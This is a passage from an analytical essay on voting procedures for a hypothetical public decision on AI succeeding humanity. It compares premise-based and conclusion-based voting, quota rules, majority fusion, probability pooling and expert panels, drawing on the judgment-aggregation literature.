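Outcome-oriented voters may not bother to lie either, because one ballot will almost never decide the result in an electorate of millions. An organised campaign is the greater risk. "Vote no three times" is an easy instruction to follow, and in the example electorate a campaign would need to persuade only about one voter in ten to give a false answer on flourishing.

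Under the basic rule, such a campaign could block succession but not bring it about, so it would make the irreversible error less likely. It would also give up accuracy and an honest public record, the main reasons for holding a premise vote.

### Choosing the procedure chooses the result

Organisers can steer the decision without anyone lying. Suppose they poll the example electorate before choosing the voting method. If they want succession, they can put the three premises on the ballot, and if they don't, they can ask about succession directly. Kornhauser and Sager point out that in courts, too, the choice of voting method determines who wins the case when the paradox arises.

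Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges hold a metavote to choose the procedure. Letting the electorate do the same does not help if voters care mainly about the outcome. Whenever the procedures diverge under the basic rule, supporters of succession are a minority. Everyone else would prefer the conclusion-based procedure because it leads to refusal, so the metavote would in effect be a direct vote on succession.

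Settling the procedure before anyone knows the voters' opinions is better, but the choice is still not neutral. Under the basic rule, the two procedures can disagree only when the premise ballot favours succession and the direct vote rejects it. Supporters of succession therefore have reason to want a premise ballot, and opponents a direct vote, even without polling data.

The order of the questions can also affect the result, as can the way organisers divide and word the premises. Suppose the electorate votes on succession and then on the premises one at a time, and must accept whatever follows from its earlier decisions. 70% vote against succession. The group then accepts the first two premises, so it has to reject the last one to stay consistent. If consciousness comes last, the group officially denies that the AI would be conscious, although 90% of voters honestly said that it would be.

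### Which procedure do people prefer?

Organisers would have less power if the public had firm views about how to count votes. The psychologist Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, tested whether people have such views with 1,092 participants. They read about seven administrators deciding whether an employee was suited to a new position, which required meeting two criteria. Four of the seven thought the employee met the first, four thought the employee met the second, and only two thought the employee met both. Each participant read one of four versions of the story and rated premise-based and conclusion-based voting on a five-point scale.

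| The position | The two criteria | Preferred voting on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants it | Young and trilingual | 35% |
| Nobody wants it | Young and experienced in managing a team | 42% |
| Much coveted | Young and trilingual | 50% |
| Much coveted | Young and experienced in managing a team | 52% |

Participants leaned towards the procedure that was more favourable to the employee. They were also slightly more willing to vote on each criterion separately when the two criteria rarely go together, as with youth and experience. Simplicity had a much larger effect than either of these factors. Participants generally found the direct vote simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it.

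The same person may also switch procedures when the wording changes. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed 260 people a similar table, in which four of seven experts judged an employee competent, four judged the employee motivated and two judged the employee to be both. When asked whether the employee was "competent and motivated", 61% gave the answer that follows from voting on each quality. That share fell to 45% when the same people, after two unrelated tasks, saw the same pattern of answers with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated".

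A second experiment, with 244 other people, replaced "and" with "or". Three experts judged the employee competent, three judged the employee motivated, and five judged at least one of these true. When the wording was positive, 57% gave the answer that follows from a direct vote, compared with 44% when it was negative. Everyone in both experiments saw the positive version first, so the order could have contributed to the difference, although Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

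Bonnefon suggests that people choose the procedure that protects against the mistake they fear more. Positive wording makes them worry about wrongly excluding a good employee, and negative wording about wrongly condemning one. If this holds for succession, a campaign warning against denying worthy minds a future might make the premise ballot more attractive, while one warning against ending humanity by mistake might do the same for the direct vote. Nobody has tested this with succession, where the stakes might lead people to think harder about the procedure.

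Voters might not understand the premise-based procedure. Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, recalls that many people in pilot studies could not apply the procedure correctly when asked to. Voters like these might reject succession on a three-question ballot without realising that their answers to the other two questions were helping it to pass.

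## Would another voting rule do better than both?

The premise-based procedure does not count how many people accept all three premises, and the conclusion-based procedure does not record which premise each opponent rejects. Other rules use more of this information or require more support for approval.

### Requiring both votes to pass

Under the basic rule, one obvious compromise, requiring a majority for each premise as well as for succession itself, adds no protection beyond that of a direct vote. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) point out in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* that whatever passes the conclusion-based test also passes the premise-based one. The premise votes can therefore never block a succession that the direct vote would approve. The example electorate refuses by 70% to 30%, as it would in a direct vote alone.

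The answers to the extra questions do show what the group thinks about each premise. Opponents of succession have no tactical reason to answer falsely, because a false answer on flourishing cannot stop a succession that wins the direct vote.

With other connection rules, requiring both votes to pass can change the decision. If either of two reasons is enough, the premise vote is stricter, so requiring both gives the same decision as the premise vote. If the rule mixes the two structures, either vote can be the stricter one, so requiring both leads to refusal more often than either procedure alone.

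### Higher quotas on the premises

Organisers could instead keep the three-question ballot but use a quota rule that requires more than a bare majority on each premise. Liu and Xia define such rules so that each question can have its own threshold.

A quota of five sixths on each premise prevents the group from approving succession against a majority, because the two procedures cannot diverge at that level of support. If flourishing requires consciousness, three quarters is enough.

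In the example electorate, the Consciousness premise passes the five-sixths quota with 90%, but the other two fail with 60% each, so the group refuses succession. Ties aside, any succession this quota approves would also win a direct vote. But the quota can block a succession that most people want. If 80% of voters accepted all three premises and 20% rejected all three, a direct vote would approve succession, but every premise would fall short of the quota.

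A quota of just over two thirds on each premise prevents only the most extreme conflict, in which the group approves a succession that nobody supports. If fewer than a third of voters reject each of the three premises, at least one voter must accept all three. But succession could still pass with very few supporters. If 99 of 101 voters opposed it, with a third of them rejecting each premise, every premise would get 68 yes votes and succession would pass with two supporters.

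Quotas could also reflect how much worse a wrong yes is than a wrong no. Suppose a wrong yes is 50,000 times as bad, voters make independent mistakes and are each right 60% of the time, and each premise is as likely to be true as false. A lead of 30 votes on every premise is then enough to justify approval. That requires a vote of 66 to 35 (about 65%) with 101 voters, but only 516 to 485 (less than 52%) with 1,001.

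Under the same formula, a lead of 30 votes out of a hundred million would be enough in a national vote, which is too small a lead to trust. The high stakes alone therefore do not imply any particular percentage. A high quota helps if 60% of voters accept a false premise in a wave of enthusiasm, but not if 90% accept it because of misleading evidence.

A different set of quotas might let the group vote on both the premises and succession without ever contradicting itself. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*, prove which thresholds satisfy various requirements of this kind. To calculate the thresholds for succession, suppose each premise needs a share t of the votes and succession needs a share u.

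- Succession must not pass while a premise fails. Its supporters might be the only people who accept that premise, so u must be at least t.
- The premises must not all pass while succession fails. They can all pass when only 3t − 2 of voters favour succession, so 3t − 2 must be at least u.

Both conditions hold only if t = 1. Every premise would need unanimous support, and a single voter could block succession.

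### Choosing the closest consistent answers

Majority fusion uses voters' answers on both the premises and succession. It scores each yes as 1 and each no as 0, averages the scores on each question, and selects the logically consistent set of answers closest to those averages. Hartmann and colleagues trace the idea to computer science, where one way to repair an inconsistent database is to replace it with the most similar consistent one.

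The average answers in the example electorate are 0.9 for the Consciousness premise, 0.6 for both Flourishing and Extinction, and 0.3 for succession. The distance of a set of answers is the sum of its four gaps from these averages.

| Answers the group could give | Gaps | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all three premises, approve | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Reject only the Extinction premise, refuse | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 | 1.4 |
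| Reject only the Flourishing premise, refuse | 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Reject both of these, refuse | 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 | 1.6 |

Any set that rejects the Consciousness premise has a distance of at least 2. Majority fusion therefore refuses succession but ties on which premise to reject. A few changed votes would break the tie, but the group would then officially reject a premise that about 60% of its members accept. Any rule that refuses succession here and gives a complete, consistent set of answers has this problem, because it must reject at least one premise and each premise has majority support. *A complete conclusion-based procedure for judgment aggregation?*, by Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre, proposes extending the conclusion-based procedure to settle the premises too, but that extension has the same problem.

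Under the basic rule, majority fusion approves succession if the share of voters who favour it plus the share who accept its least popular premise exceeds 100%. In the example, the total is 30% + 60% = 90%. The path-based rule of Alabert and Farré uses the same test.

The method of Camps and colleagues leads to the same decision and handles the tie better. If several claims together imply another, their method gives the implied claim at least as much belief as the least believed of them. The three premises together imply succession, and the least believed has 60% support, so belief in succession rises from 30% to 60%. Belief against it stays at 70%, since the method doesn't require the two to add up to 100%, so the group refuses.

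The same reasoning is then applied backwards, from the conclusion to the premises. If succession is wrong (70%), the AI would be conscious (90%) and extinction would be tolerable (60%), then the successors would not flourish. Belief against flourishing therefore rises from 40% to 60%, which equals the belief in favour, so the group leaves the question undecided. It leaves the Extinction premise undecided for the same reason, and accepts the Consciousness premise. The group would therefore refuse succession and say that the AI would be conscious, but admit that it cannot agree on which of the other two premises fails, which seems a fair description of the example electorate.

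Majority fusion can still approve succession when a majority opposes it, but only if more than a quarter of voters support it. For each premise, supporters must outnumber the people who reject it. Opponents are therefore weakest when they split equally into three groups, each rejecting a different premise. Supporters then need to outnumber only a third of the opponents, which takes just over 25% of the electorate.

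Fusion's accuracy also falls between that of the two original procedures. In a large electorate with competence p, if all three premises are true, a share p of voters accepts each premise and a share p³ accepts all three. Fusion then approves when p³ > 1 − p, so p must exceed about 0.682. With two premises, the condition is p² > 1 − p, which gives the threshold of 0.618 that Hartmann and colleagues report.

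| Rule | Example electorate | Competence needed to approve a rightful succession | Lowest direct support at which it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each premise | approve | above 0.5 | none |
| More than two thirds on each premise | refuse | above 0.667 | just above zero |
| Majority fusion | refuse | above 0.682 | just above 25% |
| Direct vote | refuse | above 0.794 | just above 50% |
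| Five sixths on each premise | refuse | above 0.833 | 50% |

The rules that protect better against approving an unpopular succession also need more competent voters to approve a rightful one. If voters have a competence of 0.6, a large electorate would reject succession under every rule in the table except the simple premise majority, whether succession was right or wrong.

Fusion can also wrongly approve when the direct vote would not. In the earlier case where 70% of voters wrongly believed that the AI would be conscious, about 34% accepted all three premises and 30% rejected any given premise, so fusion would approve.

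The result of fusion also depends on how much weight the question about succession gets, and the four questions need not have equal weight. If a gap on succession counted less than half as much as a gap on a premise, the example electorate would approve succession.

Dietrich (2011), in *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation*, shows that fusion belongs to a family of rules that give points to each of a voter's answers and choose the consistent set of answers with the highest total. In the standard contract case, fusion produces a tie on whether the defendant is liable. Reversal scoring, another rule in the family, gives an answer more points the more answers the voter would have to change to give it up. It yields a verdict of not liable, but produces a tie on whether the contract was invalid or unbroken.

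A voter who rejects everything would have to change all four answers to support succession, so their no on succession gets four points. An extinction objector would have to change only two, so their no gets two. In the example electorate, refusing because of extinction alone and refusing because of flourishing alone both average 4.4 points per voter, compared with 3.6 for approving. Reversal scoring therefore rejects succession, as fusion does, with the same tie between the two reasons.

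### Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes

All of these rules treat a voter who is 60% sure of a premise the same as one who is 95% sure. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, offer a premise-based method that takes this difference into account. The group combines its members' stated probabilities for each premise separately, then calculates the probability of the conclusion from the results and an estimate of how the premises are correlated.

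Their central condition is that the group's probability for a premise depends only on what individuals think about that premise. They also consider requiring the group to be certain of anything that everyone is certain of, including a combination of premises. With three premises like those for succession, these conditions require the group's probability for each premise to be a weighted average of the individual probabilities, with each person's weight the same for every premise. The weights can all be equal, so no one needs to be a dictator.

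In the first of the two earlier electorates, everybody was 60% sure of each premise, and in the second, everybody was 95% sure. If the premises are independent, pooling puts the probability that AI should succeed humanity at 21.6% for the first electorate and 85.7% for the second. The second electorate should approve if wrongly approving succession is less than about six times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The voters still have to judge that ratio themselves, but pooling gives them a probability to compare with it.

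Suppose that in the example electorate, a yes vote means 90% confidence in a premise and a no vote means 10%. Average confidence is then 82% for consciousness and 58% each for flourishing and extinction. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is about 28%, so the group rejects succession. Even if every voter were certain, the probability would be only 32.4%.

If a group assumes that the premises are independent, it can give succession a positive probability even when every voter gives it zero. Suppose each third of the electorate is certain that a different one of the three premises is false and that the other two are true. The average probability for each premise is two thirds, and multiplying the averages gives succession a probability of about 30%. To match the voters' unanimous zero, the group has to take the correlation between the premises from the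 voters' own opinions instead of assuming independence.

A more serious drawback of averaging is that it never makes the group more confident in a premise than its most confident member, even when the members have separate evidence. Averaging therefore suits voters who share most of their evidence, but it wastes information when they don't. It also gives voters a reason to exaggerate, because an opponent of AI succession who is 60% sure that the AI would be conscious can lower the group's average by reporting zero.

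### Specialists on the facts, the public on extinction

Few voters have time to study machine consciousness, animal and human welfare, and the ethics of extinction. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* describes a distributed premise-based procedure, in which different people specialise in different premises. A majority of the relevant specialists decides each premise, and the group derives the conclusion from their decisions.

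Specialising can make people more accurate, but fewer people then judge each question. List calculates how much more accurate they must become to make up for this. If 51 people with a competence of 0.6 split into three groups of 17, their competence must rise above about 0.668 for each group to do better than all 51 would have done. If they start at 0.75, it must rise above about 0.878.

A panel of a few hundred people who were less easily misled could be more reliable than a national electorate, because real voters share so much evidence that most of them add almost nothing. If voters were independent, the same calculation would seem to rule out a panel, since no realistic improvement could make up for losing millions of them. However, less theory supports using a panel than supports ordinary voting. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* notes that earlier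 comparisons of accuracy assumed that everybody answers every question.

For succession, one panel could judge whether the AI would be conscious, another could judge whether it would flourish, and the public could vote on the Extinction premise. In the example electorate, 60% accept that premise, so the outcome would depend on the panels. The group would approve succession if both panels said yes, even though 70% of the public started out against it, and would refuse otherwise.

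The panels' findings might change voters' minds. If every voter accepted a finding that the successors would be conscious and flourish, those who had doubted that they would flourish would have no objection left. Direct support for succession would rise from 30% to 60%, and the two procedures would agree. If the doubters distrusted the panels, they could vote no on the extinction question instead, and just over a third of them would be enough to block succession. The arrangement therefore works best when people trust the specialists, but in that case a direct vote held after the panels reported would give the same answer.

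The main objection is that the supposedly factual premises contain value judgments. Two scientists could agree on everything an AI would feel and do, and still disagree about whether its life would go well, because one thinks only pleasure matters and the other cares about achievement. Their training doesn't give them more authority than the public on that question. Whether an AI would be conscious is closer to an ordinary factual question, but a panel would still have to decide how sure it must be before answering yes, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

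Organisers could ask specialists whether the AI would have pleasures or achieve its aims, and let the public decide which of these makes a life go well. But this adds premises, which creates more ways for the results to conflict with what people think about succession as a whole.

The choice of specialists can also determine the result. In List's example, a committee of three air pollution experts should warn residents if particle levels exceed a limit and if exceeding it raises the risk of disease. The first expert accepts both claims, the second only the claim about the level, and the third only the claim about the risk. If the second judges the level and the third judges the risk, the committee issues a warning. If they swap tasks, it rejects both claims. Experts on consciousness disagree about the basic theory, so whoever appoints the panel would have much the same power over the result.

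### How close can any rule come to the best decision?

These rules can be judged against the Bayesian calculation by Hartmann and colleagues, in which an outsider who knows p and q weighs all the votes. The outsider multiplies the odds in favour of a premise by p / (1 − p) for each vote by which yes leads no, and approves succession if the final odds that it is right exceed the cost ratio.

No rule can do better on average if the inputs are correct, and a simple premise vote often comes close. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) show that premise-based voting is better than any other procedure at reaching the truth, given certain conditions on which procedures are acceptable. They add that it is not always easy to put into practice, so decision-makers face a trade-off.

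Suppose 100 people vote like the example electorate, so that yes leads by 80 votes on consciousness, 20 on flourishing and 20 on extinction. The table shows what the outsider should conclude under different assumptions. In the last two rows, the 100 voters share so much evidence that they count as only ten independent voters, which reduces the leads to 8, 2 and 2.

| Competence | Independent voters | Probability of each premise before the vote | Probability that succession is right |
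|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.52 | 100 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.52 | 100 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 50% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20% | 11% |

The same ballots can therefore justify near certainty that succession is right or strong confidence that it is wrong. Nobody knows which row is correct, because we don't know how competent voters are to judge machine consciousness or how independent their opinions are.

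The starting probabilities are even more open to dispute, because they are opinions about the premises on the ballot. Someone who thinks only living things can be conscious will start near zero, and no realistic result will change that person's conclusion. If the public voted on which starting probabilities to use, it would be voting on the premises twice.

Hartmann and colleagues advise erring on the side of trusting advisers, and suggest that this may explain why people often treat reports such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's on global warming as revealed truths. A mayor has the authority to decide how far to trust a council's views on a harbour, but it is hard to see who would have the authority to make such a judgment for humanity. The Bayesian calculation is therefore more useful for testing voting rules than for deciding on succession.

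### Can premise voting respect unanimity?

A more modest demand is that a premise-based rule never overrule a unanimous conclusion. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, ask when this is possible. They require the group's answer on each premise to depend only on voters' answers on that premise, and the group to accept any premise or conclusion that every voter accepts.

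Their theorem covers finite groups of at least three people and rules that always give complete and consistent answers. It says that these demands force one person to dictate the group's answers on the premises if and only if three conditions hold:

- At least three premises belong to a single minimal contradiction, meaning a set of claims that cannot all be true but could be if any one were removed.
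- Some minimal contradiction disappears when two of the premises in it are reversed.
- A chain of inferences, with help from other claims under discussion, leads from every premise or its denial to every other.

The three premises for succession meet the first condition, because accepting all of them while refusing succession is a minimal contradiction. They meet the second, because the contradiction disappears if the group rejects both consciousness and flourishing. They fail the third, because rejecting one premise never helps to prove another true, since a single false premise already explains the refusal. Accepting premises can still help to show that another is false. For example, a group that refuses succession but accepts consciousness and extinction can infer that the successors would not flourish.

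A rule for succession can respect unanimity without a dictator, but simple majority voting on the premises does not always respect unanimity. Dietrich and Mongin prove that the first two conditions force a dictatorship if the rule must also treat every premise and every denial of a premise in the same way. Majority voting treats them in the same way, and it can approve a succession that every voter rejects. The quota of just over two thirds avoids this by making a premise harder to accept than to reject.

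If flourishing requires consciousness, a majority vote on the premises cannot approve a succession that nobody wants. Only the premises about flourishing and extinction can then cause a conflict, so no minimal contradiction contains three premises. When both pass, fewer than half of the voters reject each one, so at least one voter must accept both. Whether a premise vote carries this risk therefore depends on whether an unconscious AI could flourish.

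The guarantee also depends on what counts as a premise. Suppose organisers put succession itself on the ballot as a fourth premise and treated the connection rule as the conclusion. The example electorate would accept the premises about consciousness, flourishing and extinction but reject succession. Together these answers imply that the connection rule is false, although every voter accepts it.

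Not everyone thinks a group must respect unanimity on a conclusion. Dietrich and List, in their work on pooling, cite Mongin's point that such agreement can be spurious, because people may agree on the conclusion without agreeing on any basis for it. Voters who all oppose succession for incompatible reasons are an example. Each would think most of the others had misjudged the facts or the ethics. But they would all still want the same decision, and a quota of just over two thirds would prevent the group from overruling them.
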